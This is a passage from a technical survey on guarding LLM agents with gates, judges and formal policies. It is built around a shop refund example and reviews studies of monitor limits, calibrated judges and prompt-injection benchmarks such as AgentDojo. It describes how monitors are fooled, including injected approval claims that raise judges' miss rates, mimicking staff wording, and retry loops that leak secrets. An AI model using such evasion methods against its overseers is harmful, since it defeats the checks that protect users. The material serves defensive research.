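The rule "never more refunds than approvals" does not fit, because it needs either a counter that can decrease or a comparison between two counters that only increase. Ray notes that such comparisons can restore the full power of counters that can decrease. Theorem 6 requires two counters that can decrease, so it does not show that this one rule is impossible to analyse.

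The shop can avoid the difficulty by giving every approval its own number and requiring each refund to name an existing, unused approval. Refunds can then never outnumber approvals. The approval number serves as the key, each approval moves from issued to used, and no counter has to decrease. The new rule is stricter because, if each approval records its order, it also prevents an approval for one order from being used to refund another.

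### Rules that compare sessions

Secrecy raises a problem that more memory does not solve. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that arranges meetings. It can read the user's whole calendar, but it may share only the times when the user is free, and its proposals must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free at ten and at eleven. The assistant offers ten when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, but eleven when that appointment is a confidential job interview and everything else is the same. Someone who knows this pattern can learn about the interview from the offer.

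The violation is the difference between the two sessions. Neither session contains a fault on its own, because ten and eleven o'clock are both free, the user has agreed to share free times, and the assistant has to offer one of them.

Computer scientists call the underlying requirement non-interference, which means that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. Pandey and colleagues use a version that lets through the information the user has agreed to share. For any two traces t and t′ that the assistant could produce:

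if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the public input, including the task's purpose, and hi(t) is the private context. D selects the part of the private context the assistant may use, in this case the free times. The outgoing messages are obs(t), and α keeps only the details that matter to the policy, such as the time offered.

Schneider already excluded rules of this type because they cannot be checked on each run separately. Pandey and colleagues go further in Theorem 3, proving that a monitor that checks one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of such a rule. When a trace is compared with itself, both sides of the formula are identical, so every trace on its own obeys the rule. Any alarm about a single trace is therefore false, and a monitor without false alarms can never raise one. This holds whether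 the monitor is a four-state machine or the most capable language model.

The researchers tested this on nine language models, running ten variants of the calendar case three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in any of their 30 runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three runs, but it also blocked one in a harmless control run. All nine reliably blocked an openly forbidden email, so they weren't simply permissive. When the models saw both sessions side by side, eight recognised the leak in all 30 runs, and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it in 17.

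A developer can therefore look for such leaks by running the assistant repeatedly with different secrets and comparing the results. Because a language model's output is partly random, one difference proves little, and even many runs give only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues ran 80 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence for the cases they tested. Their first analysis had mistakenly found a leak because the program counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, even though the times offered were the same.

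**A stricter rule for single traces.** A gate can still prevent this kind of leak if the developer accepts false blocks. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule than that. For example, one of his automata has two states, *no file read* and *file read*, and forbids sending any message in the second. If the agent sends nothing after reading a secret, its messages cannot depend on the secret. This rule would be useless for the meeting assistant, which has to read the calendar before it can propose a time. Pandey and colleagues suggest giving the part of the system that writes the proposal only the list of free times, so that the reasons cannot influence the proposal.

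Tracking labels allows a less drastic rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted". Anything a program computes from a secret is also secret, and a conversation with a language model takes on the labels of everything the program has sent to it. A tool can then reject any argument with the wrong label. Garby and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof in Lean.

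One of their examples shows how a monitor that follows a single run can protect against leaks found by comparing two runs. A program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a certain secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for the value of x. If the system allowed the second message and labelled the conversation "secret" from then on, the answer would be protected when the secret is true. But when the secret is false, the program sends no second message, the conversation stays public, and the answer "false" reveals the secret.

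The system therefore stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because of what a different run would reveal. The rule it enforces, that no message that depends on a secret may enter a public conversation, is a safety property. This rule is stricter than non-interference, since it would also stop a program that sent the second message and then never asked for x.

Stopping a program can reveal information. In the example, an observer who sees the run fail can conclude that the secret is true. Like most guarantees of this type, the theorem permits this leak because it covers what a program outputs, not whether it finishes. The leak is usually small, but it can grow if an attacker can repeat the attempt. Garby and colleagues describe how an automatic retry loop in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks labels, would let an attacker extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

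The stricter rule need not make an agent much less useful. Garby and colleagues built an agent in their language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the labels mainly keep untrusted text from controlling payments. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

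## What can be guaranteed when a classifier supplies the facts?

Ray's first theorem covers only gates whose facts are always correct. The "staff override" label comes from a classifier, so a gate that relies on it will sometimes miss violations or block legitimate calls. In Ray's account, a judge scores each proposed call for how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks every call that scores at or above a threshold. The remaining guarantees are about how often the gate errs.

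### Trading misses for false blocks

Suppose the shop's judge scores each claim of staff approval as a high, medium or low risk, and the shop knows how often false and genuine claims get each score:

| Score | Share of false claims | Share of genuine claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only claims with high scores, it misses 30% of the false claims and blocks 5% of the genuine ones. If it also blocks claims with medium scores, it misses 5% of the false claims but blocks 20% of the genuine ones. Blocking a random share of the claims with medium scores gives a miss rate in between.

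No other rule based on these scores does better. The cheapest way to catch false claims is to block the score with the highest ratio first, then the next highest. Any rule that skips a high ratio and blocks a lower one instead pays more false blocks for the same number of catches. Ray's Theorem 2 applies this argument, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, to gates in general:

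lowest possible false-block rate at miss rate β = roc_I(β)

Here I is the information available before the call runs, and roc_I is the curve produced by blocking the highest ratios first. A wrapper that reprocesses the same information cannot do better than this curve, because its output is also a rule based on I. In the example, any gate that misses at most 5% of the false claims must block at least 20% of the genuine ones.

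The limit depends on what I includes. A second judge that reads the same message can add information to the first judge's score. In one of Ray's checks, averaging three judges gave an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge. But any number of judges that read only the message are still limited by the curve for the message itself.

Extra information can improve the curve but never worsen it, because the best rule can ignore information that doesn't help. A particular language model may still do worse with more context, because prompting rarely makes it follow the best rule.

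Ray tested whether judges take into account the source of an instruction. He took the final tool call from 123 AgentDojo tasks and made two versions of each case with identical wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other from a tool's output, which had no authority to give it. A judge given only the call cannot do better than chance. When the judges were also given the source, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter version did so in 15 pairs and scored the other 108 equally, and the smallest model scored every pair equally.

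Even an informative score may have no threshold that works well. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, studied a score that estimates whether a proposed action depends more on the user's request or on outside text. At the threshold that flagged no authorised actions, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with a Llama model and 18 of 48 with a Gemma model. The score shifts towards "attack" whenever the agent has to look something up, such as the account number of a payee the user has named.

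Current general-purpose models do much better on some tests. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 98% of unsafe steps derived from AgentDojo and blocked 1% of the safe ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 caught 99% and blocked 8%. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful, Gemini caught 83% of unsafe steps and blocked 17% of safe ones, and Claude caught 89% and blocked 28%. Because the results differ this much between tests, a shop would have to measure the trade-off between catching violations and blocking safe steps for its own kind of violation.

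### Errors over a whole session

A low miss rate per call can become a high one per session. If a session contains H calls that break the rule, and the judge misses each independently with probability β, then:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a miss rate of β = 5% and H = 10 calls, this probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a miss rate of 2%, it is about 18%. It is much lower if violations are rare. If each of the ten calls has only a 10% chance of breaking the rule, a 5% miss rate gives 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)¹⁰, or about 5%.

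Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that misses a disguised request once will probably miss it again. Without this assumption, a developer can add up the error probabilities of the steps to get an upper limit of Hβ, or 50% in the first example. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that 40% is also a valid upper limit if the error rate at each step is at most 5% given that all earlier steps went right, which is a weaker condition than independence.

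A session is less likely to contain at least one error when errors tend to occur together. If the judge's misses all fell in the same 5% of sessions, that chance would be 5%. Li measured the correlation between errors in a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack, and found values from 0 to 0.78 depending on the model and the data. A developer who has not measured this correlation should use the sum of the miss rates for each call. To keep the risk per session to at most 5% over ten calls, the miss rate per call must then be at most 0.5%.

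### A certificate from past violations

In practice the shop does not know the distributions in the table above. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, sets a threshold from examples without assuming any particular distribution. Ray's Theorem 4 applies it to a gate. For a risk of at most δ per session of H calls, the developer does the following:

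1. Collect n calls that are known to break the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Divide the permitted risk among the calls: τ = δ/H.
3. Calculate k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is zero, block everything.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means the old violations and the next one are equally likely to have come in any order. The next violation's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the k lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than τ. Summing this bound over H calls gives δ.

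The gate can allow a call only if k is at least 1, which requires:

n ≥ 1/τ − 1

For τ = 0.5%, the shop needs at least 199 known violations. With 198, the procedure blocks every call, including legitimate ones. The certificate remains true because no violation can get through when every call is blocked.

The guarantee is also an average over the random choice of both the calibration examples and the next case, as Angelopoulos and colleagues define it. A shop that happens to collect unusual examples can therefore end up with a gate that misses more violations. With exactly 199 violations in the calibration set and no tied scores, the chance that the gate's true miss rate exceeds 0.5% is 0.995¹⁹⁹, or about 37%.

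*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the miss rate stays below the target with high probability over the calibration data. This takes about three times as many examples. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives a requirement of about 300 examples for a 1% limit with 95% confidence. The table extends the same calculation to other limits, assuming independent examples.

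| Limit on misses per call | Violations needed, average guarantee | Violations needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |

These are the minimum numbers at which the gate can allow any calls. At the minimum, the threshold equals the lowest score of any known violation, so a single violation that the judge scores as harmless can make the gate block most legitimate calls.

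Ray also describes a certificate for whole sessions, which counts a recorded session as a failure if any violation in it scores below the threshold. The developer no longer has to divide δ by H, so 19 recorded sessions are enough for a 5% limit per session, regardless of length. But this requires entire sessions to be exchangeable with future ones.

The per-call certificate requires only that the violations be exchangeable. A rise in the share of customers who lie doesn't affect it, as long as the judge scores the new lies similarly to the old ones.

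### Why all 23 judges blocked everything

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo. He treated the 97 user tasks as acceptable and the 35 goals of injected attacks as violations. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. The judges received only the instructions, without tool calls or earlier conversation, so they often could not tell who had given an instruction. The scores are weak evidence of how the same models would perform inside a working agent.

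When he calibrated the judges for a miss rate of 5%, every one of them blocked everything. The arithmetic above fully explains this. He split the data in two, so each calibration half contained 17 or 18 of the 35 violations. With H = 1:

(17 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.9

(18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95

Both round down to zero. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, and one more violation in the larger half would have allowed a threshold. The result therefore reflects the size of the data set and is not evidence that the judges were poor.

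At a target of 10%, k is 1 and the judges' quality begins to matter. Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the violations but blocked 78.0% of the acceptable tasks. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target. The test was similarly inconclusive for 42 of the 92 combinations of judge and target. Another 26 met the target even at the upper end of the interval, and the remaining 24 blocked everything.

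False blocks were much rarer in a smaller, easier test with 60 written tool calls. At a 10% target, the smallest Qwen model still blocked every acceptable call, but the 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58% and the 7-billion-parameter model only 3%. All three satisfied the same certificate, which limits misses but not false blocks.

### When new violations differ from old ones

A calibrated threshold can fail completely on new data even when the classifier still looks fairly accurate. Li calibrated classifiers on one collection of network traffic and used them on another. Each classifier was meant to output a set of labels that contained the right one at least 90% of the time. On the new traffic, the sets never contained the right label, and almost all were empty. One classifier still ranked the right label first in 78% of cases, but its confidence scores no longer fitted the threshold.

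Rahman and colleagues give an upper limit for such changes. If P is the distribution of the calibration data and Q that of the new data:

expected miss rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

Here α is the calibrated limit, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the distance is 0.1, a limit of 0.5% becomes 10.5%. The formula helps only if the developer knows the distance or an upper limit on it. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new kind removes the extra term.

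Writing the same action in a different format can change a judge's behaviour. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote AgentDojo calls from JSON into shell commands with the same content. For four of five specialised safety models, the share of safe calls blocked rose by 21 to 47 percentage points, while the larger general-purpose models hardly changed. TS-Guard, one of the four, went from 7.8% to 29% but also caught slightly more violations, so a certificate on missed violations could have remained valid while the gate became much less useful. A short parser that turned the commands back into JSON removed the effect, but it would not work for arbitrary code.

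**Changes made by an attacker.** Ray's Theorem 5 covers an attacker who alters the text that the judge reads, for example by adding up to a certain number of tokens to a tool's output. Let η be the most that any permitted change can add to the miss rate, at any threshold. A gate calibrated on ordinary violations then satisfies:

P(at least one miss) ≤ min(1, δ + Hη)

With a certified risk of 5%, ten calls and η = 0.02, the limit is 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25. An attack that adds two percentage points per call thus makes the limit five times as high.

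The shop can restore the original limit by calibrating to a stricter target of δ/H − η per call, if that number is positive. Here δ/H is 0.005, so an η of 0.02 makes the target negative, and the gate has to block everything. If η were 0.002, the target would be 0.003 and the shop would need at least 333 known violations.

To use the theorem, the shop needs an upper limit on η that covers every permitted change, including wordings that nobody has tried yet. Testing selected attacks gives only a lower limit. Ray lists verifying the upper limit for changes of wording as an open problem.

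His test shows how large η can be. He added the same 16-token text to each of the 35 violations and kept the threshold at 0.5. The text claimed prior approval, much as the laptop buyer did. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive.

| Judge | Missed without the addition | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 11.4% | 71.4% |
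| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The two Claude models missed fewer violations with the addition, though this could be chance. For the eight affected judges, η is probably at least 0.2 if an attacker may add 16 tokens. Over ten calls, δ + Hη then exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer limits the risk. For the Claude models, the result from a single harmless wording does not show that η is small.

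### From a judge to a router

In Theorem 5, the attack changes only the judge's input. The proposed call, its effect and the correct verdict stay the same. A misleading message to the shop's router also changes the state, which determines the calls the agent can make. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the tool calls that follow.

The theorem does apply if the shop treats the routing decision itself as the action. The action is then opening the refund state by staff override, which breaks the rule unless an authorised employee has approved the refund. The customer's wording affects only what the router reads, not whether the refund was approved, as the theorem requires. H becomes the number of times the router runs in a session, which is one in the refund machine. A limit on false overrides also limits the refunds that depend on them, because the false label has to come first.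 It does not limit the harm an agent can do after a correct label.

The router must also output a score for "staff override", because a label alone provides no threshold to adjust. For judges that return only a verdict, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* searches instead for a prompt with a certified miss rate.

The greater obstacle is the size of η. A customer can copy an employee's exact words, so a false claim can get any score that a genuine one gets. Ray's Proposition 3 implies that, in that case, a gate that lets no false claim through must also block every genuine approval. The formula is valid for a router that reads the customer's own words, but η may therefore be so large that the limit is useless. The limit could be more informative when an attacker controls only one short field of an order, although 16 tokens were enough to mislead most of Ray's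 judges.

### What an agent does after a block

The curve in Theorem 2 assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect the judge's later inputs. In a session they do, because an agent whose call is blocked may give up, ask the customer, or try another way.

Ray's Proposition 2 uses two imaginary agents to show why this matters. Each makes a first request that breaks the rule with probability q, and the judge gives every request the same score. If the gate allows the first request, both agents behave harmlessly afterwards. If the gate blocks it, agent A also continues harmlessly, but agent B makes another request, which breaks the rule with probability p. To avoid all misses, the gate must block the first request in both cases and also the second one from B. The expected number of legitimate requests it blocks is:

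agent A: 1 − q

agent B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. Recordings made without a gate contain no blocks, so they look the same for both agents. No analysis of those recordings together with the judge's scores can determine which figure applies.

A developer who knows how the agent responds to blocks can calculate the best gate. Theorem 3 shows that this is a linear programming problem when the model of the agent is finite and the number of steps is fixed. The best gate needs at most two fixed policies and picks one at random at the start of each session.

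Ray worked through an example in which a blocked agent tries once more. The first request gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of those requests break the rule. The other requests get a low score, and 20% of them break it. The second request always gets the same score. It breaks the rule 60% of the time after a blocked high-scoring request, but only 2% of the time after a blocked low-scoring one. With the risk per session limited to 5%, the expected number of legitimate requests blocked is:

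| What the gate uses | Legitimate requests blocked per session |
|---|---|
| One fixed score threshold | 1.137 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.863 |
| The whole history, including blocked requests | 0.551 |

The best gate blocks both requests after a high score. After a low score, it allows the first request in about 35% of sessions. In the rest, it blocks the first request and allows the second. The refund machine could not follow this policy, because a blocked call leaves its state unchanged. It would need extra states that record the block and the score.

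**Reruns with a working agent.** Ray also ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through AgentDojo under three conditions, with 949 sessions in each. Two conditions had a gate, each with a different judge and threshold.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
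| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four in five calls. Blocking calls at random, at the judge's rate in each of AgentDojo's four settings, would have let roughly 14 attacks through if each attack needed a single call and the agent never retried. The judge therefore seems to have done better than random blocking. In the workspace setting, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so blocking 85% of calls there only reduced the share of completed tasks, from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant overall.

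The reruns also confirmed that blocks change later behaviour. Ray compared 389 sessions with and without a gate, matched by task and attack. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some agents apparently responded to a block by doing something else that allowed the attack to succeed. A replay of recorded sessions could not have revealed these cases, because it removes the blocked calls and leaves everything else unchanged.

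Other live tests showed that the effect of blocking a call depends largely on whether the agent recovers. Ahad and colleagues followed an agent protected by AttriGuard, which checks whether the agent still proposes a call when outside text has less influence. When planted text conflicted with the user's request, the guard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of these cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user lost the intended result every time. In the version they tested, some blocks switched off the check on the agent's next calls, so 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran unchecked.

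*TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards, Tool-Guard and PG-Checklist. Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the data-changing calls it checked, and 91.7% of the sessions with a block still ended safely. PG-Checklist blocked 32.2%, and only 64.6% of its sessions with a block ended safely. In 101 harmless sessions, PG-Checklist approved none of the calls the user had authorised, and 100 of these sessions failed.

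This feedback also weakens the conformal certificate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that exchangeability is hard to maintain across an agent's steps because earlier decisions change which situations arise later. Violations that an agent attempts after a block may differ from those in sessions recorded without a gate. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) corrects for such changes by reweighting calibration examples, but only if the developer can quantify the change. The shop would therefore need to run the gate with the real agent and label what it attempts after each block.

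## How can the damage from a wrong route be limited?

A customer can copy an employee's exact words, so no router that reads only the chat can rule out a false "staff override" label. Training and filtering the router make such errors rarer. The shop can also limit what a label can do, so that a false one does little damage.

### Taking the state from records

The most direct repair removes the label from the transition. Employees enter each approved refund in a staff system behind a login, and the machine looks there instead of relying on the chat:

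before: pay if eligible(o) or label = "staff override"

after: pay if eligible(o) or an unused approval for o is on record

The laptop buyer's message may still get the label "staff override", but the shop has no approval on record for the laptop, so the gate blocks the refund. Genuine approvals still work as before, as long as employees record them.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a general gate built on this principle. Before each tool call, a program called the adapter takes a snapshot of the company's data and works out the facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order. LeanGuard combines these facts with its own journal of earlier calls. It never treats text inside a tool result or the agent's own account of what has happened as evidence.

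A policy can contain permits, requirements and forbids. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these hold:

- at least one permit covers the call
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it
- no forbid applies to it
- every check runs without an error

Because of the last condition, missing data always leads to a block, even where a FORBIDDEN rule in NOMOS would let the call through.

Some actions also need the customer's consent. In LeanGuard, a confirmation works only once, for one exact call and one version of the data. In the paper's main example, a customer is exchanging an item, and planted text tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the call because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed anything. The agent then asks the customer, and the corrected call goes through.

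The policies are programs in Lean, which lets the researchers prove that, for every policy and every history, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. The proof assumes that the adapter reports the data faithfully, that every call that matters passes through LeanGuard, and that the policy itself is right. A language model drafted the tested policies and people corrected them, so the proofs would not reveal a rule that both had overlooked.

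The proof also doesn't cover how consent is recorded from the conversation. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent wrongly, in one case by leaving out a payment limit the customer had set. The shop would face the same problem if its agent could write to the table of approvals, because the agent could record a customer's false claim and the gate would accept it.

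Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed data and broke the formal policy. With it they made none, as the design guarantees. A language model judging the sessions against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of those with LeanGuard, compared with 9.7% of those without it. Some of these flags were mistakes, but others concerned rules the researchers had not formalised, such as a ban on handing customers to a human too early.

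They also used DTap, a benchmark of direct and planted attacks on agents. The results below are for the version of LeanGuard that tells the agent which rule a blocked call broke.

| Measure | No gate | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: planted attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
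| DTap telecoms: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| DTap telecoms: ordinary tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The small overall drop on τ²-bench could be due to chance, although success on the retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. On DTap, the agents could read records but not change anything, which stopped many attacks but also every ordinary task in travel, finance and law. The telecoms results are better evidence, because ordinary tasks there rarely needed to change data. On DTap, 10% of sessions without the gate and 14% with it had no verdict, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

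LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data in the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the gate. The harm was in the agent's reply, which might, for example, give a false bill amount or ask for card details under a pretext. The shop's agent could likewise tell the laptop buyer that a refund was on its way.

### Letting code choose the next step

A system can check records to determine whether a refund has approval, but something still has to decide which step of a procedure comes next. In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the bank BMO Financial Group measured what happens when a language model makes this decision. Their system turns a written procedure into a reviewed graph of small tasks. A model carries out each task and returns a result in a fixed format, and ordinary code then follows the graph's arrow for that result.

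The comparison version uses the same graph, tasks and tools, but lets the model choose the next task itself. The table gives the share of cases each version completed correctly in all three attempts.

| Workflow | Model | Code chooses | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms support | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Telecoms support | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 20.0% |
| Bank disputes | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 84.0% |
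| Bank disputes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 34.0% |

The differences are large, but these were ordinary cases with no attacker. The researchers chose the models partly for their low price, and a stronger model might lose less. The experiment also changed two things at once. It let the model choose the next task, and it removed the check that the graph had an arrow to that task from the current one. A model that could choose only among permitted next steps would probably have done better than the results in the last column.

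The shop can make several decisions without its router. A "request a refund" button beside each order would identify the order and the request, so no text would need interpreting. Employees would enter approvals on a page that customers cannot open. The router would then handle only the messages that neither the button nor the page covers.

Code that chooses the next step still depends on the results it receives. Suppose one task in the shop's graph asked a model whether a staff member had approved the refund. The laptop buyer's message could lead the model to answer "yes", and the code would follow the arrow for that answer. The model would still be deciding the route, but from inside a task. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a run can follow permitted transitions and still rest on a wrong judgment, and that a mistake in the graph would make the system enforce the wrong procedure every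 time.

### Enforcing transitions in the database

A gate in front of the agent does not check changes that reach the data another way, such as a refund that a colleague makes by telephone. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) puts the rules next to the data instead. A developer writes each rule in a language similar to SQL, the usual language for database queries. A program then rewrites every query so that the database checks the rules while running it.

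One experiment tested a database rule that enforced a small state machine. An item in state A could move to B, an item in B could move back to A or on to C, and C was final. The table began with 1,000 items in state A, and the test ran 1,000 updates, 30% of which were invalid, such as a move from C to B. The database accepted invalid updates without the rule, but with it blocked every invalid update and allowed every valid one. GPT-5.2, which checked each update against a description of the machine, was also right every time but took about 100 times as long.

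The result shows that a database can apply a transition table exactly and quickly. It provides little evidence about misleading requests, because every update explicitly specified its move.

For the shop, the more useful feature is that a rule can consult other tables. Summers gives the example of a purchase order that may go from "created" to "approved" only if the approver is on the list of managers. The shop could write a similar rule:

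an order may become "refund approved" only if the order is eligible, or the approvals table holds an unused approval for it from a current employee

This rule would stop the laptop refund whatever label the router had assigned. A bare list of legal transitions would not, because it includes the move from *identified* to *refund open*. The rule would also block a second refund for the kettle that a colleague had already refunded, provided the colleague's software writes to the same table, because an order that is already "refunded" has no legal move to "refunded".

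However, the database controls only its own records. If the agent sends a refund through an outside service and updates the order afterwards, the database can reject the update only after the money has gone. The shop has to record the refund first and let the payment service act only on recorded refunds. It also has to choose whether the database silently drops a row that violates a rule or cancels the query with an error. After a silent drop, the agent could continue as if its update had worked.

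The method checks one query at a time, and Summers leaves rules about an agent's whole session to future work.

### Checking each action against its purpose

Some misuse involves no false record and no illegal transition. For example, someone might use a recruitment system's general messaging skill to send a job offer too early. A check has to consider the action's purpose to catch this kind of misuse.

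**The user's purpose.** Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, derive the purpose from the user's request. As in the blog post's design for a meeting agent, a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, and a compiler turns it into an automaton. The model sees only the request and the tools' documentation. Sapien's policies can also save a tool's result and use it later. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a policy could read:

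`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender), amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))`

The full stop means "then", and `@past` saves the list of transactions. The two conditions are short programs that compare the payment with that list, so the agent may pay only a person who sent money last week, and only a matching amount. The automaton stores saved values along with its state, so two sessions in the same state can have different permissions.

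If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list on a web page, the initial policy cannot cover the tasks because they are not available until the agent fetches the page. Sapien then adds a further policy to cover them. This gives the page as much power over the agent's actions as the user's own request, including any tasks added by an attacker who can edit the list.

The researchers tested the policies assuming that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if the policy allowed no sequence of tool calls that would achieve it. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of allowed tools blocked 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and attacks that use the same tools as the task itself, Sapien blocked 64.6% and the list blocked 32.4%. Agents with Sapien completed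 one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task on average, which was most of the running time.

These results assume that the user's request is honest. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not judge whether the request is harmful. This suits a personal assistant, where the danger comes from planted text. In the shop, the user is the customer, who may also be the attacker. A policy written from the laptop buyer's message could permit the £900 refund because the buyer asked for it.

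*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that treats the user's request as untrusted. The system builds a profile of each agent's purpose from, in order of precedence, the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. A language model compares each request with the profile and labels it benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something it is not for) or malicious.

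On 887 generated requests to 35 agents, the profile raised the average F1 score over the four labels from 45% to 79%. The comparison model received the same policies and configuration in raw form, so the gain came from organising the information. The score rose most for out-of-scope requests, from 8% to 76%. Language models wrote and screened the requests, but 98 of the 100 reviewed manually were correctly labelled.

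The second test checked more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs for successful attacks. It compared the results with those of AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

| Monitor | AUROC | Successful attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |
| Profile of the agent's purpose | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |

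The last two columns use an alarm threshold of 0.5. With about 2,480 successful attacks in the data, they imply roughly 100 false alarms for AlignmentCheck and over 700 for the profile-based monitor. The profile-based monitor's higher AUROC means it ranks runs better overall, so another threshold could suit it better, but a company would have to find that threshold with its own data. This monitor also checks a run only after it has finished, which is too late to stop a payment.

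Neither kind of intent check would reliably catch the laptop buyer. Refunds are part of a support agent's purpose, and the message asks for one in ordinary words. The buyer lies about whether an employee approved the refund, which the check can't determine from the agent's purpose. Like any text classifier, an intent check also misses some violations and blocks some legitimate requests. Copty and colleagues call their monitor an empirical approximation, not a formal verifier. Intent checks are better suited to the early job offer, where the message itself reveals the violation, although neither paper tested such a case.

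A fallible check is safest as an addition to the fixed rules. If a call needs the approval of both the gate and the check, then:

allowed calls = (calls the gate allows) ∩ (calls the check allows)

An attacker who fools the check can still make only the calls that the gate allows. Tiffany and colleagues use language-model judges in this way. A judge may decide whether an email is a faithful summary of a document, but the fixed part of the policy still determines who receives it. The drawback for the shop is that the check can mistakenly block calls that the gate would have let through.

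### Labels that only narrow permissions

The shop can apply the same idea to the router. In the original machine, the label "staff override" gives a session more rights than the customer had. Under a stricter rule, a label can only select among rights that the logged-in person already has.

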